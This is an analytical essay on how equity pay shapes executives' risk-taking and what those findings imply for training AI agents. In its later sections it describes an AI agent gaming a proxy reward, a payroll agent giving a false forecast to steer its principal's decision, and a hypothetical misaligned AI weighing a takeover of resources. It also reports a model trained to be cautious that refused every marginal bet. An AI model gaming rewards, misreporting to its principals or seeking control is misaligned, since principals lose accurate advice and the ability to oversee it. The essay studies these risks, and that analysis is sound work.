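Gormley and colleagues also showed directly that boards change pay in response to risk. They studied firms in industries whose workers had handled a chemical that the US government later listed as a carcinogen. A listing suddenly exposed these firms to lawsuits and new regulation. Over the next three years, their boards gave chief executives new pay with lower vega and delta than boards at unexposed firms did. A one-point rise in volatility would have added about $7,600 less to the value of a year's new pay, and a 1% rise in the share price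 about $12,900 less. The executives also cashed in about $2 million more in options in the year of the listing than executives at similar firms did. Anyone who looked only at the correlation between pay and risk could easily mistake these responses for the effect of pay on risk.

### Hedging in gold, oil and gas

Hedging shows an executive's attitude to risk fairly clearly, because a firm can hedge without changing what it produces. Tufano (1996), in *Who Manages Risk?*, studied North American gold-mining firms, which can protect themselves against a fall in the gold price by agreeing in advance to sell gold at a set price. He found that firms hedged less when their managers held more options and more when their managers held more shares. He found little support for theories that firms hedge to maximise shareholder value.

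Theory predicts this for risk-averse managers, but it is still a correlation within one industry. A board that wants to offer investors a bet on the gold price might both grant options and discourage hedging.

A change in US accounting rules allowed a better comparison. Until 2005, firms could grant most options without reporting any cost. The new rule, FAS 123R, made them deduct the options' estimated value from their profits, and many firms granted fewer. In *The Causal Effect of Option Pay on Corporate Risk Management*, Bakke, Mahmudi and colleagues (2016) collected detailed hedging data on oil and gas firms. They compared firms that had paid their chief executives in options with two groups that had less reason to change: firms that had not used options, and firms that had already chosen to report options as a cost. The first group began to hedge far more than the others. This result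 fits Tufano's but is harder to attribute to the boards' tastes, because the accounting rule, not the oil market, prompted the change in pay.

### Takeover protection and newly discovered liabilities

Another approach is to compare how differently paid executives respond when an outside event changes their situation. In the mid-1990s, court decisions in Delaware, where many large US firms are incorporated, made hostile takeovers easier to resist. Executives of those firms could then be more cautious, because a buyer who thought the firm could do better was less likely to replace them.

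Low (2009) found in *Managerial risk-taking behavior and equity-based compensation* that managers lowered their firms' risk by 6% in response. Most of the reduction came from firms whose chief executives had a low vega. Low's 2006 working paper put the reduction at those firms at more than 10%. The lower risk reduced shareholder value, and the firms responded by giving managers stronger incentives to take risks.

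The Delaware decisions changed executives' job security but not their pay. Low's study shows that executives with different pay responded differently to the same event, but boards had chosen that pay earlier, perhaps for reasons that also affected how the executives responded.

Gormley and colleagues ran a similar test using the chemical listings, comparing 143 exposed firms with 341 firms in related industries. The listings came in five years between 1985 and 2004. According to earlier work by two of them, a typical potential liability was about 5% of a firm's assets. Nobody could immediately adjust an executive's existing shares and options, so executives faced the new risk with holdings that boards had designed for the firm's earlier level of risk.

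The variance of the share price, which is the square of its volatility, rose by about 0.10 at the average exposed firm, from a sample average of 0.23. Where the chief executive's vega was one standard deviation above average, it rose by about 0.15. Executives with higher vega did less to offset the new risk:

- They cut research spending less and built up less cash.
- They were 2.5 percentage points less likely each year to buy an unrelated business.
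- They reduced borrowing by about one percentage point less, although this difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers added controls for the firm's size, profitability and investments.

The high-vega executives left more of an unwelcome risk in place but did not seek out new risks. This effect is milder than "risk-taking" suggests.

Gormley and colleagues knew which industries had used a chemical but not which firms, so some of the "exposed" firms may have had no exposure. That error would probably make the effects look smaller than they were. A more serious problem is that bold executives may have both sought high-vega pay and stayed calm when the chemical was listed. The results held after controlling for the executive's age and tenure and the firm's financial health, but none of the controls measures boldness directly.

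### The accounting change

*Stock Options and Managerial Incentives for Risk Taking* (Hayes, Lemmon and Qiu, 2012) used the accounting rule to test whether options affect risk across US firms. The rule changed the reported cost of options but not their real cost or their effect on an executive's incentives.

After the change, options fell by about 17 percentage points as a share of chief executives' pay. Firms partly replaced them with bonuses, ordinary shares that executives could not sell immediately, and long-term awards. Vega dropped significantly, while delta changed only modestly. If options had been driving risk, firms should have become safer, but Hayes and colleagues found little evidence that they did, and no matching decline in risky investment or borrowing.

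They also found that firms facing the largest accounting charges cut options the most, and that the cuts were generally unrelated to how much a firm stood to gain from risk-taking, judged by measures such as its research spending. They concluded that options had become popular more because of favourable accounting than because boards wanted to encourage risk. Dittmann, Yu and Zhang disagreed, because their model matched actual pay contracts much better when they assumed that boards wanted to encourage risk. The two findings are compatible if boards wanted to encourage risk, but not enough to accept a visible drop in reported profit.

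Carline and colleagues re-examined the same rule using a different measure of risk. They treated each firm as a portfolio of business lines and estimated each line's risk from the share prices of firms that operated only in that line. For example, if a firm closed a semiconductor business and opened a packaging business, its estimated risk would fall to the extent that packaging shares were steadier than semiconductor shares. The measure excludes the effects of news, rumours and disclosures that affect only the firm's own shares.

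The study covered 1,327 firms from 1999 to 2011, excluding 2005. At firms with above-median option costs before the rule, annual volatility fell by 8.3 percentage points relative to the other firms, about a fifth of its previous average of roughly 41%. These firms' spending on research, buildings and acquisitions did not change significantly. They moved into safer lines of business, closed riskier ones and reduced their cash holdings, perhaps to pay for the restructuring.

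This measure uses the volatility of whole industries, so a firm can appear to become safer when its industry calms down, even if its managers do nothing. The main comparison accounts for lasting differences between industries and for changes that affect all firms alike, but not for a single industry becoming calmer. The years before the rule included the collapse of technology shares after 2000, so this could matter if many heavy users of options were technology firms. Carline and colleagues found no difference in trend between the two groups before 2005, and the opening and closing of business lines suggests that managers made some real changes, but the estimate of 8.3 points may still be too high.

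### Grants on a fixed schedule

Shue and Townsend (2017), in *How Do Quasi-Random Option Grants Affect CEO Risk-Taking?*, identified changes in option pay that happened at different times in different firms, using data on chief executives at 1,500 large and medium-sized US firms from 1992 to 2010. Many boards set option grants for two or more years at a time, largely to avoid negotiating every year.

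Some boards fix the value of each grant. An executive might receive options worth $1 million in 2001 and 2002, then a larger grant in 2003 when a new plan begins. Executives sometimes renegotiate early, so Shue and Townsend used the length of the previous plan to predict when the next one would start. In the predicted years, the value of new grants grew about 15% more than in other years.

Other boards fix the number of options. When share prices across an industry rise, new grants become more valuable for executives who get a fixed number of options, but not for those who get a fixed value. Shue and Townsend compared how risk changed in the two groups after the same movement in industry share prices.

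Both methods gave similar results. A 10% increase in the value of new options raised share-price volatility by 2.8 to 4.2%. With the predicted start dates, for instance, a firm's volatility would rise from the median of 29% to about 30.1%.

Several checks support the view that increases in option pay caused the rise in risk. Risk did not rise significantly in predicted start years when option pay stayed level or fell. The start years did not coincide with more product announcements, more debt coming due or fewer chief executive departures. In years when no plan was in force, firms that had used one kind of plan also reacted similarly to industry share prices as firms that had used the other.

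Only about 30% of the yearly observations of executives with option pay came from these plans. But when Shue and Townsend reweighted their sample to resemble other firms, the effect became slightly larger. Gormley and colleagues, commenting on an earlier version of the paper, objected that boards might consider the effect on risk when choosing a plan's type or length. Shue and Townsend partly address this objection in the published version by relying on the timing of increases within plans.

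### Why the results differ

Three teams studied the same accounting rule and came to different conclusions, and Shue and Townsend found a clear effect where Hayes and colleagues had found almost none. The studies differ in more than the size of the effect:

| Study | Change in option pay | Main comparison | Measure of risk | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hayes and colleagues | Fewer options after 2005 | Before and after the rule | Share-price volatility, borrowing and investment | Little change |
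| Bakke and colleagues | Fewer options after 2005 | Oil and gas firms with and without affected option pay | Hedging | Much more hedging |
| Carline and colleagues | Fewer options after 2005 | Firms with high and low option costs | Volatility of the firm's industries | Down by about a fifth |
| Shue and Townsend | More options at scheduled times | Firms at different points in their plans, or on different plans | Share-price volatility | Up 2.8 to 4.2% for 10% more options |

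Chance alone probably doesn't explain the gap. If the relationship that Shue and Townsend estimated held for large changes, halving an executive's new options would lower volatility by 6 to 10 percentage points. A general fall of that size after 2005 should have been easy to see. But they warn that their estimates apply to moderate changes of about 10 to 15% in existing packages.

The awards that replaced options probably explain part of the difference. Shue and Townsend point out that many of the new share awards paid nothing unless the executive met a performance threshold, and rising amounts above it. Such awards resemble options. By 2008, nearly 40% of equity awards had a performance condition, and the standard pay database lacks the detail needed to calculate their vega, so vega may have fallen much less than measured. Ordinary shares cannot explain the missing effect, because replacing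 options with them should have made risk-averse executives more cautious.

Executives also kept the options they already had. In the study of chemical listings, options and shares granted before the listing still supplied almost half of the executives' vega three years later. Shue and Townsend found that a new grant had three to five times as much effect when it was large relative to the options an executive already held. Because executives keep their old options, a cut in new grants would work slowly, and a study covering only a few years could miss much of its effect.

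Firms also had good reason to expect the accounting rule. They had debated it for years, and Gormley and colleagues note that more than a hundred had voluntarily adopted the new method as early as 2002. The rule then applied to every firm at about the same time, and the 2008 financial crisis soon disrupted share prices everywhere. Bakke and colleagues and Carline and colleagues dealt with this by comparing firms that relied on options to different degrees, and both teams found the effect that Hayes and colleagues had not.

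This makes the study of grant cycles better evidence than the lack of an effect after 2005. But the positive results do not fully confirm one another. Using a measure that ignores borrowing, Carline and colleagues found that executives changed their lines of business. Shue and Townsend found that executives borrowed more, and detected no clear change in investment. Only one team might be right about the effect of options, or executives might use different methods to raise risk than to lower it.

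Some of the disagreement may come from real differences between executives. Billings and colleagues predict that vega encourages risky investment only up to a point, after which executives with large option holdings begin to protect what they have. Carline and colleagues cite studies in which firms with higher vega hoarded cash or had steadier share prices. If the effect changes direction as holdings grow, two careful studies of executives with different holdings could reach opposite results.

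### What shares do on their own

There is less evidence about shares, because most researchers have focused on options. Most of that evidence concerns delta, which reflects an executive's options as well as their shares.

Some studies find that a high delta makes executives more careful. In the study of chemical listings, exposed firms cut borrowing more and saved more cash when their chief executive had a higher delta. Carline and colleagues, like Low, found that a higher delta went with lower risk. The gold-mine managers who owned shares hedged more, which fits this pattern.

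Armstrong and Vashishtha found the opposite. In their sample of 13,233 yearly observations from 1992 to 2007, firms whose chief executives had a higher delta took more risk of every kind. They suggest that valuable projects are often risky, and that an executive with a large stake in the share price will accept the risk to get the value. The result depends on assuming that certain factors affect pay without directly affecting risk. One of these is how much cash a firm holds, but a cautious firm may well hold more cash.

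Both views could be correct in different circumstances. An executive with many shares has good reason to pursue a risky project that offers a high return, but also to cut risks that offer none, such as a chemical liability or, unless the executive expects the gold price to rise, exposure to that price. The studies that found caution mostly looked at the second kind of risk.

### What kind of risk executives took

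Borrowing accounted for nearly half of the increase in volatility that Shue and Townsend found. Suppose a firm worth $100 million has no debt. If its business loses 10% of its value, shareholders lose 10%. If the firm first borrows $50 million and pays it out to shareholders, their shares are worth $50 million, and they lose 20% of that when the business suffers the same loss. An executive can therefore make an option more valuable by borrowing, without starting any new projects. In Shue and Townsend's study, a 10% increase in new options raised a firm's debt by about 1.3%.

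They found no statistically significant effect on investment, but their estimates were imprecise. Using the predicted start dates, they estimated that 10% more options raised total investment by about 1.2%, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of about 3% to a rise of about 5%. Options might therefore have increased or reduced research and expansion by a meaningful amount without the study detecting it.

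Executives may also prefer risks they can protect themselves against. A firm's shares can fall because the whole market falls or because something goes wrong at that firm. An executive worried about the market can sell other shares or bet against an index, but it is much harder to insure privately against a problem at the firm, such as the failure of a new drug. Armstrong and Vashishtha argue that vega should therefore encourage market-wide risk more than firm-specific risk.

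Their results fit this argument. Executives with a 10% higher vega ran firms with about 1.3% more market-wide risk, but vega was not clearly related to firm-specific risk. When firms made acquisitions, executives with a higher vega tended to buy targets that added more market-wide risk than other firms they could have bought. New products and technologies mostly carry firm-specific risk, so a board that granted options to encourage invention might instead get a firm that rose and fell more with the economy.

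The finding on firm-specific risk is less certain than the one on market-wide risk, because a standard statistical check cast doubt on its assumptions. Carline and colleagues used a similar measure and found that both kinds of risk fell after the accounting change, with firm-specific risk falling more.

Shue and Townsend found that options had about twice as much effect in finance and technology as elsewhere, but the difference could have arisen by chance. A stronger effect in finance would be plausible, since banks and investment firms can change their risks quickly. Cheng, Hong and Scheinkman, in *Yesterday's Heroes*, found that finance firms that paid their executives more, after allowing for the firm's size, had more volatile shares and more exposure to subprime mortgages. Their explanation is that when pay depends on the share price, a riskier firm has to offer more to attract an executive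 who dislikes risk. High pay at the firms that took the most risk before the 2008 crisis is therefore weak evidence that pay caused the risk-taking.

Very large option grants may produce extreme results. *Large Option Grants to CEOs Appear to Hurt Investors*, from the National Center for Employee Ownership, summarises a 2007 study of 950 US firms by Gerard Sanders and Donald Hambrick. Firms that gave their chief executives very large option grants had much more variable share-price performance than other firms, and performed much worse than expected. Because boards chose how to pay their executives, the study can't establish that the grants caused these results. A struggling firm, for example, might offer a huge option grant because no good executive would join it for less.

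Some of the added risk may lie in how firms treat their staff rather than in their finances. *CEO Risk Taking Equity Incentives and Workplace Misconduct* reports a positive relationship between vega and workplace misconduct, and uses the accounting change to test whether the relationship is causal. A firm that mistreats its staff risks fines and lawsuits, and the staff bear much of the harm.

### Whether the risk was worth taking

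The clearest losses in these studies came from too much caution. Low found that Delaware firms lost value by taking less risk. After the chemical listings, firms often bought large, unrelated businesses with steady cash flows, and their share prices tended to fall when they announced the purchases. Executives with a high vega made fewer of these purchases, so in this case their options probably saved shareholders money.

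Carline and colleagues also conclude that caution hurt firms. They used Tobin's Q, which compares a firm's market value with the recorded value of its assets, as a sign of how good its opportunities are. After the accounting change, the average Q of the industries where heavy users of options operated fell by 0.316 relative to other firms, or about 12% of its earlier level. This is indirect evidence of a loss, because a high Q means that investors expect good returns from firms already in an industry, while a newcomer might have to pay a lot to enter or might fail.

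Evidence that adding options creates value is harder to find. *Swinging for the Fences*, a 2013 draft by Shue and Townsend, reported slower dividend growth and mixed effects on investment and profitability. An option may stop a fearful executive from making a bad acquisition, but a larger one may only persuade a confident executive to borrow. To get the first result without the second, a board has to know how cautious its executive already is, which most of these studies could not measure either.

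## Which lessons from executive pay carry over to AI agents

Executives are often cautious because most of their savings are in one firm and they could lose their job, but an AI agent has no savings or career. *Programmable Incentives*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, argues that classical incentive theory, built for human agents whose effort is hard to observe, does not fit organisations that use AI agents. Some of the theory's lessons still apply, because developers can accidentally recreate managers' incentives when they base an agent's rewards on its results.

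### Wealth and effort

The manager with a 1% stake refused a project that had equal chances of leaving the firm worth $60 million or $150 million. Without the project, the firm was certain to be worth $100 million. If developers trained an AI agent on the same 1% share, counted in millions of dollars, its expected reward would be 1.00 without the project and 1.05 with it. Training that maximises expected reward would favour the project, however far apart the two outcomes were for the same average.

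Firms also give managers large stakes to make them work hard, but this makes the managers more cautious. Developers don't face this trade-off in training, because multiplying every reward by the same positive number does not change which behaviour has the highest average reward.

So a linear share need not make an AI agent cautious. This assumes that training maximises the average of the reward the developers specified, but common methods can fail to do this.

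### How training can distort a share

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a popular way to train reasoning models, compares several answers to the same question. It subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose some answers recommend a gamble and the rest recommend a certain $100 million. If the gamble turns out the same way for every answer that recommends it, the division removes the size of the win or loss and leaves only which choice did better. A gamble with a 60% chance of making the firm worth $110 million and a 40% chance of making it worthless usually beats the certain $100 million, so training favours it, even though it is worth only $66 million on average.

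The distortion shrinks in large groups if each answer's gamble has its own outcome. Forecasting is closer to the case where it doesn't shrink, because every forecast in a group concerns the same event. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained Qwen3-4B to predict the results of gene experiments and rewarded it with the logarithmic score, which is a proper scoring rule. With GRPO, the model's calibration error was 0.29. Without GRPO's division by the standard deviation, the error was 0.04, and two other common training methods did about as well. That division had removed the score's incentive to report honest probabilities.

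Normalisation also changes which tasks count most. According to *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026), on pass-or-fail tasks with success rate p, GRPO with large groups maximises the average of 2 arcsin √p instead of the average of p. A gain of one percentage point then counts about five times as much on a task with a 1% success rate as on one with a 50% rate.

Some developers clip rewards, cutting off anything above or below a limit. If they cap the 1% share at 1.2, the original project gives the agent 0.6 or 1.2, an average of 0.9, so the agent refuses it and becomes as cautious as the manager. Bereket and Leskovec tested a different kind of clipping, which limits how much one update can change the model, and found that it caused no bias in the forecasts.

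An algorithm that tries to maximize its average payoff can still come to favor safe actions because of the order in which it gathers evidence. *Risk Preferences of Learning Algorithms* (2022) studies a simple learner that usually takes the action with the highest average payoff so far and occasionally tries another at random. If a safe action and a risky one have the same average, the learner can end up choosing the safe one almost always. After a run of bad luck it rarely tries the risky action, so its low estimate lasts a long time, whereas it soon corrects a high estimate because it keeps trying the action. The proof covers only choices between a certain payoff and symmetric gambles.

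### Attitudes to risk in language models

A language model may also have learned an attitude to risk from human writing or from its developers' examples. Researchers measure this attitude by asking models to choose between sure amounts and gambles. In *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (2025), Song, Liu and colleagues found that two models, including o1-mini, were more risk-averse than the people they surveyed.

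Many newer models are close to risk-neutral when the stakes are small. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) had models choose between a 50% chance of 20 tokens and a sure amount between 5 and 15 tokens. They used these choices to estimate each model's certainty equivalent, the sure amount it values as highly as the gamble. A risk-neutral model scores about 9.5, because the offers come in whole tokens and it starts taking the sure amount at 10. GPT-4.1 scored 7.57, GPT-5.1 9.29 and GPT-5.6 9.49.

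That neutrality did not hold at higher stakes. When the gambles were in dollars and their average value rose from $10 to $10 million, four leading models became more cautious. GPT-5.6 Sol was neutral at $10, but at $10 million it would give up about 8% of the average value to avoid the gamble. For Claude Sonnet 5, that share rose from 10% to 24%. A company that tested an agent on small decisions could therefore underestimate how cautious it would be with large ones.

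Some models were also more cautious when choosing for a person than for themselves or another AI. Claude Opus 5's certainty equivalent, the guaranteed amount it valued as much as the gamble, was 9.10 tokens when choosing for itself, 7.98 for a person and 9.48 for another AI. Kimi K3's figures were 9.60, 7.76 and 9.18. GPT-5.6 Sol chose the same way for all three.

Mikaelson and colleagues think newer models are more neutral because they more often calculate the average and act on it. Older models usually calculated it correctly too, but let details of the scenario change their decision. Opus 5 still does this. When asked to invest teachers' pensions, it chose a steady return over a riskier one with a higher average, partly because a shortfall would hurt pensioners more than a surplus would help them. This resembles the company that accepts lower average earnings to be sure of paying its lenders.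 An agent that ignores such details and maximises average dollars could advise that company badly, even though it does not favour predictable outcomes.

A model's choices between gambles may be a poor guide to the advice it gives. *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs* (Fish, Sosa and Murthy, 2026) tested 54 models and kept the 29 that answered competently and consistently. These were slightly more risk-averse than the 547 people in the study. Models often treated small gambles as maths problems, and differed clearly from one another only at stakes of about $1,000 or more.

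Fish and colleagues then asked the models to respond to real people's dilemmas, such as whether to pay for training in a new career. A model's answers to a questionnaire about activities such as skydiving predicted how risky its advice was, but its choices between gambles did not. A company that wants to know whether an agent would recommend an ambitious product should therefore test it on product decisions rather than gambles.

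None of these models would have kept its winnings, so the studies measure stated preferences rather than responses to pay. They do show that an agent can be cautious without any of a manager's personal reasons for caution.

### Rewards with a floor

A reward that cannot fall below some minimum works like an option. Suppose the payroll agent can release an update now or test it first. Testing it first guarantees the company a gain of $60,000. Releasing it now has a 90% chance of gaining $100,000 and a 10% chance of losing $2 million by paying thousands of people the wrong amount. On average, releasing it now loses $110,000.

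The agent earns one point for every $10,000 the company gains and loses one for every $10,000 the company loses. The table shows its average reward with different floors:

| Lowest possible reward | Release now | Test first |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | −11 | 6 |
| −50 | 4 | 6 |
| −10 | 8 | 6 |
| 0 | 9 | 6 |

With a floor of −10 or 0, the agent does best by releasing the update untested. Testing becomes the better choice only if the floor is below −30, equivalent to a loss of $300,000.

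A floor on an agent's losses can arise without anyone setting one. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) models an agent whose budget rises and falls with its rewards, and which stops operating when the budget reaches zero. Any loss beyond the remaining budget falls on someone else. In the paper's example, an AI assistant can give a user a moderate answer, with a 90% chance of gaining 10 points and a 10% chance of losing 20, or an extreme answer, with a 95% chance of gaining 10 points and a 5% chance of losing 100. The moderate answer is worth 7 points on average and the extreme one 4.5. But if the user has only 10 points of patience left and this is the last exchange, the assistant can't lose more than 10. Its average score is then 8 for the moderate answer and 9 for the extreme one.

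Future rewards favor the moderate answer instead. If the user had 30 points of patience left, the extreme answer would still be better in the last exchange, by 8 to 7. But it would also have a 5% chance of ending the conversation, while the moderate answer could not end it. With enough exchanges left, the assistant would choose the moderate answer. Hedge fund managers who could lose their jobs showed the same pattern in Drechsler's model.

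Managers have limited liability because nobody can take more from them than they own. Developers can make a training penalty as large as they like, so the limit on an AI agent's losses is partly a design choice. But a large penalty works only if the agent encounters it. If each release has a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing a disaster and the agent trains on 1,000 releases, there is about a 90% chance that it never sees one. The agent could then learn to release untested updates as if disasters were impossible. Training on simulated disasters would help, as long as the agent treats them like real ones.

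### A share of the wrong thing

Paying a manager in stock gives them a reason to raise the stock price, whether or not the firm becomes more valuable. An AI agent that earns a share of any proxy has the same incentive to raise the proxy. Suppose the payroll agent can make a real improvement that adds $1 million to this year's profit. It could instead add $3 million by postponing maintenance and pushing customers to sign contracts early, which would cost the company $4 million next year. If its reward is a share of this year's profit, it chooses the manipulation. A larger share doesn't help, because it multiplies both rewards equally. If the agent loses its reward when an audit catches the manipulation, it will prefer the real improvement only if audits catch the manipulation more than two-thirds of the time.

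The company could instead ask its head of payroll to judge two years later how much the program had been worth. That judgment could count costs that this year's profit leaves out, such as hidden bugs. But the agent could sway it more easily than a profit figure, by writing persuasively or by designing the program to impress the head of payroll at the expense of the people who use it. Profit has another weakness as a reward for a single agent, because it depends on thousands of other decisions and one good recommendation may barely change it.

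The better measure depends on what the agent can influence. Profit suits an agent that advises on a whole business and doesn't help prepare the accounts. A later report suits an agent whose work is too small or too slow to show up in profit, if the reviewer relies on evidence the agent didn't write. Managers may have only a few dozen reporting periods to learn how to distort their results, while a model can get thousands of attempts in training. Small models have already learned in training that answering "Unknown" with zero confidence earns reward.

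### Horizons and copies

A later report on how the work turned out may come too late to influence an AI agent. Managers care about next year's share price if they still own shares, and about their reputations if they want another job. Developers may score an agent's work minutes after it finishes, and problems that appear later don't change that score. If a program's bugs take two years to appear, the developers may have replaced the model that wrote it by then. They could train a successor on the report, but the prospect of that report would influence the original agent only if it cared about future rewards.

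AI agents face something like a labour market, because developers keep the versions that score best. This can reward gambling. Suppose ten versions of an agent each run one firm. Five choose an option that leaves the firm worth $100 million for certain. The other five each take a separate gamble that leaves the firm worth $40 million or $150 million with equal odds, an average of only $95 million. There is a 97% chance that at least one gamble succeeds and a gambler scores best. If each version instead ran 1,000 firms and developers compared averages, a gambler would have the highest average only about 1% of the time.

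Copies of the same model also tend to make the same mistakes. The investor with $1 million spread over 100 firms wanted every manager to accept the project because the projects succeeded or failed independently. If one AI model runs all 100 firms and misjudges the market the same way everywhere, the projects may succeed or fail together. The investor would then end up with either $600,000 or $1.5 million. This is the gamble the single manager refused, and an investor with the same logarithmic utility would refuse it too.

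Each copy's share would still give it a reason to accept, because the average value of its own firm has not changed. No reward based on one firm's result can account for what the other copies are doing, so someone who sees all the firms, such as the investor, an insurer or the model's developer, has to limit the shared risk.

### The case for making AIs risk-averse

Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes training AI agents to be cautious about their own resources by having them value extra money and computing power less the more they have. Such an AI would take a guaranteed $40 over a 50% chance of $100, even though the gamble is worth $50 on average.

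The reason for the proposal is safety. Suppose an AI has goals its developers never intended and sees a 50% chance of seizing control of the universe's resources. If it is neutral about risk, only an offer of more than half of those resources would persuade it to cooperate. Forethought suggests aiming for the utility function

u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w),

where w is the AI's wealth in dollars. Utility can never exceed 1, however rich the AI becomes, so a 50% chance of everything is worth at most 0.5. If the AI thinks there is a 51% chance that people will keep a promise to pay it x dollars, it cooperates when 0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)) is greater than 0.5. That takes about $394, or roughly ten cents a day at a 10% discount rate.

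This function has constant absolute risk aversion, which means that the AI makes the same choice about a gamble however much it already owns. It therefore doesn't grow bolder as it gets richer, and trainers can check its choices without knowing what it owns. An AI with this function that would refuse each of a series of independent gambles would also refuse the whole series. Many other kinds of risk-averse agent would accept a long series of such gambles that they would refuse one at a time, so they might act boldly if they cared about the wealth of their many copies.

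The payment scheme fails for an AI that is almost certain it could take over, because people would have to convince it that it was even more likely to be paid. A reader of Forethought's newsletter asked whether this would remove "warning shots", since an AI would rebel only when nobody could stop it. Forethought's plan to pay AIs for revealing unwanted goals would partly solve this problem, because it would warn people without a failed rebellion. But the plan depends on AIs accepting the offer while they are still weak enough to need it.

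An overly cautious AI could cause other problems. It might choose a near-certain chance of stealing $10 over a 51% chance of earning $394. It might also refuse useful instructions that slightly raise the risk of what it considers a catastrophe. For that reason, Forethought advises against combining this kind of risk aversion with an unrestricted goal of maximising welfare.

It is also uncertain whether an attitude learned on small gambles would carry over to a chance of taking over the world. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tested smaller changes in stakes and question format. They wrote descriptions of a risk-averse character and trained two Qwen and two Gemma models to behave as if the description were always in their instructions. The models became more risk-averse, including at much higher stakes. When the question format changed, the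 best Qwen models made the intended choice 90 to 95% of the time, compared with 46 to 57% for models trained directly on the original format. On Gemma, direct training did as well or better.

The larger Gemma model became too cautious and refused every bet in a test where each was only just worth taking. All four models also showed a stronger preference for immediate rewards. This could make it harder to motivate them with delayed payment, which Forethought proposes for work that people can't evaluate yet.

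### When caution meets a share

A risk-averse AI that earns a share of the result is in much the same position as the manager. Suppose it has Forethought's utility function and chooses between the certain $100 million and the project worth $60 million or $150 million. The table shows how the size of its share affects its decision:

| Share of the firm | Pay without the project | Sure sum worth as much as the project | Decision |
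|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $1,000,000 | $600,069 | Refuse |
| One millionth | $100 | $95.20 | Refuse |
| One ten-millionth | $10 | $10.40 | Accept |

With a 1% share, the AI values the project at barely more than its worst outcome, so it would refuse even if success made the firm worth trillions. The AI again prefers predictable results, which the share was meant to prevent.

The AI accepts this project only if it would earn less than about $50 without it. Adding a salary doesn't change this, because this AI's attitude to risk doesn't depend on its wealth. A tiny share can work if the AI has no other way to gain, but a bribe of a few dollars could then outweigh it.

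A less risk-averse AI could be given a larger share. Forethought calculates that an AI 10,000 times less risk-averse would still cooperate for about $3.94 million, or roughly $1,000 a day, and would accept the project with up to about $500,000 at stake. So developers have to choose between an AI that is cheap to keep loyal and one they can safely reward with a substantial share.

The developers could also offset the AI's risk aversion by making pay rise faster as results improve, as Forethought suggests and as hedge funds try to do with cautious traders. Let v be the result on a scale from 0 to 1. A payment of −100 × ln(1 − v) dollars gives the AI a utility of v, which makes it risk-neutral about the result. Results of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 earn about $29, $69 and $139. As with the similar formula for the manager with logarithmic utility, the developers have to know how risk-averse the AI is.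 If it is half as risk-averse as they think, the same payments lead it to gamble, and if it is twice as risk-averse, it stays too cautious.

The conflict may be avoidable if the AI doesn't regard its training reward as its own money. Forethought distinguishes risk aversion about resources from risk aversion about the score used in training. Developers could in principle train an agent to be cautious with its own resources but risk-neutral about the company's earnings. In practice, the two attitudes may be hard to separate. In Dhoot and colleagues' experiments, training Gemma models to be cautious with their own resources also made them somewhat more cautious with a user's money.

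### Whose attitude to risk

So far we have assumed that the principal wants the highest average value, but many principals don't. A large investor may be nearly risk-neutral about one firm's result, while a family that owns only that firm may reasonably prefer the certain $100 million. Rethink Priorities' *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* offers two models for deciding whose attitude to risk an agent should follow. The agent can be a proxy that takes the risks its user would take, or an off-the-shelf tool with an attitude fixed in advance, which users consider when deciding whether to use it.

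The proxy model suits the family better, because the agent would adapt to the family's situation. The tool model is easier to test and gives the developer more control over reckless users. Rethink Priorities points out that developers have their own interests and duties, since an agent that takes wild risks can expose them to lawsuits and moral blame. A user's consent also doesn't cover risks to other people. For example, the staff whose wages the payroll program calculates have not agreed to an untested release, even if the family accepts the risk to its own firm.

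A proxy also has to find out what its user wants. Rethink Priorities considers learning from users' past choices, asking them directly and modelling their preferences, and warns that some methods are much more reliable than others. In Fish and colleagues' study, people's choices between small gambles for real money did not predict whether they preferred bold or cautious advice about their own dilemmas, but their answers to a questionnaire about risky activities did. A developer who set an agent's attitude to risk with a few coin-toss questions could easily give the family an adviser it would not have chosen.

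## Keeping the forecasts and removing the motive to steer

To pay an agent a share of the result, a principal has to measure that result and decide how much risk the agent should take. A principal that can't do both may prefer to keep paying for accuracy but change how it scores the forecasts, so that the agent can't raise its pay by steering the outcome. Researchers have proposed several ways to do this, but each requires the principal to do something awkward, such as sometimes choosing the worse plan or leaving some forecasts unread.

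### When a conditional forecast can be correct

Most of these schemes use conditional forecasts, partly because there may be no correct ordinary forecast. Boeken and colleagues give a simplified example from the Covid-19 pandemic. If a forecaster puts the chance of many infections above 50%, the government imposes social distancing and few people are infected. If the forecast is 50% or lower, the government does nothing and many are infected. Every forecast is therefore wrong. But the forecaster can correctly predict few infections with distancing and many without it.

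Boeken and colleagues prove that a correct conditional forecast is guaranteed to exist only if the condition covers every way the forecast could affect the outcome. Suppose the payroll company asks how likely an on-time release is if it keeps its current team. If the engineers read a forecast of 30% and start looking for other jobs, the forecast has changed the outcome even though the company kept the team. In Hudson's example, a diner asks for a forecast about each nearby restaurant but not about each dish. The forecaster can lead the diner to order something cheap by predicting a disappointing meal. A principal can reduce this influence by describing its possible actions in more detail.

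An agent may do better by giving a false conditional forecast even when a correct one exists. The payroll agent, for example, put the present team's chance at 25% instead of the true 50% so that the contractor would be hired.

### Choosing at random

That lie went unpunished because the company never tried the plan the agent lied about. Chen and colleagues solve this by having the principal choose a plan at random, giving every plan at least a small chance. The principal then divides the agent's score by the probability that the chosen plan had of being selected.

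Suppose the company follows the better-looking plan 90% of the time and the other plan 10% of the time. The table shows the agent's expected Brier score if it is honest and if it claims that the present team has only a 20% chance:

| Scoring | Honest forecasts | Team's chance understated |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score | −0.24 | −0.20 |
| Brier score divided by the plan's probability | −0.44 | −0.53 |

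Dividing each score by the probability of choosing that plan makes honesty the agent's best strategy, which random choice alone wouldn't do. A plan that the company chooses 10% of the time counts ten times as much when chosen, so both plans carry equal weight in the agent's expected score. The agent can't change those weights by making one plan look worse, so the lie lowers its expected score by 0.09, the square of the 30-point gap (0.3) between the forecast and the truth.

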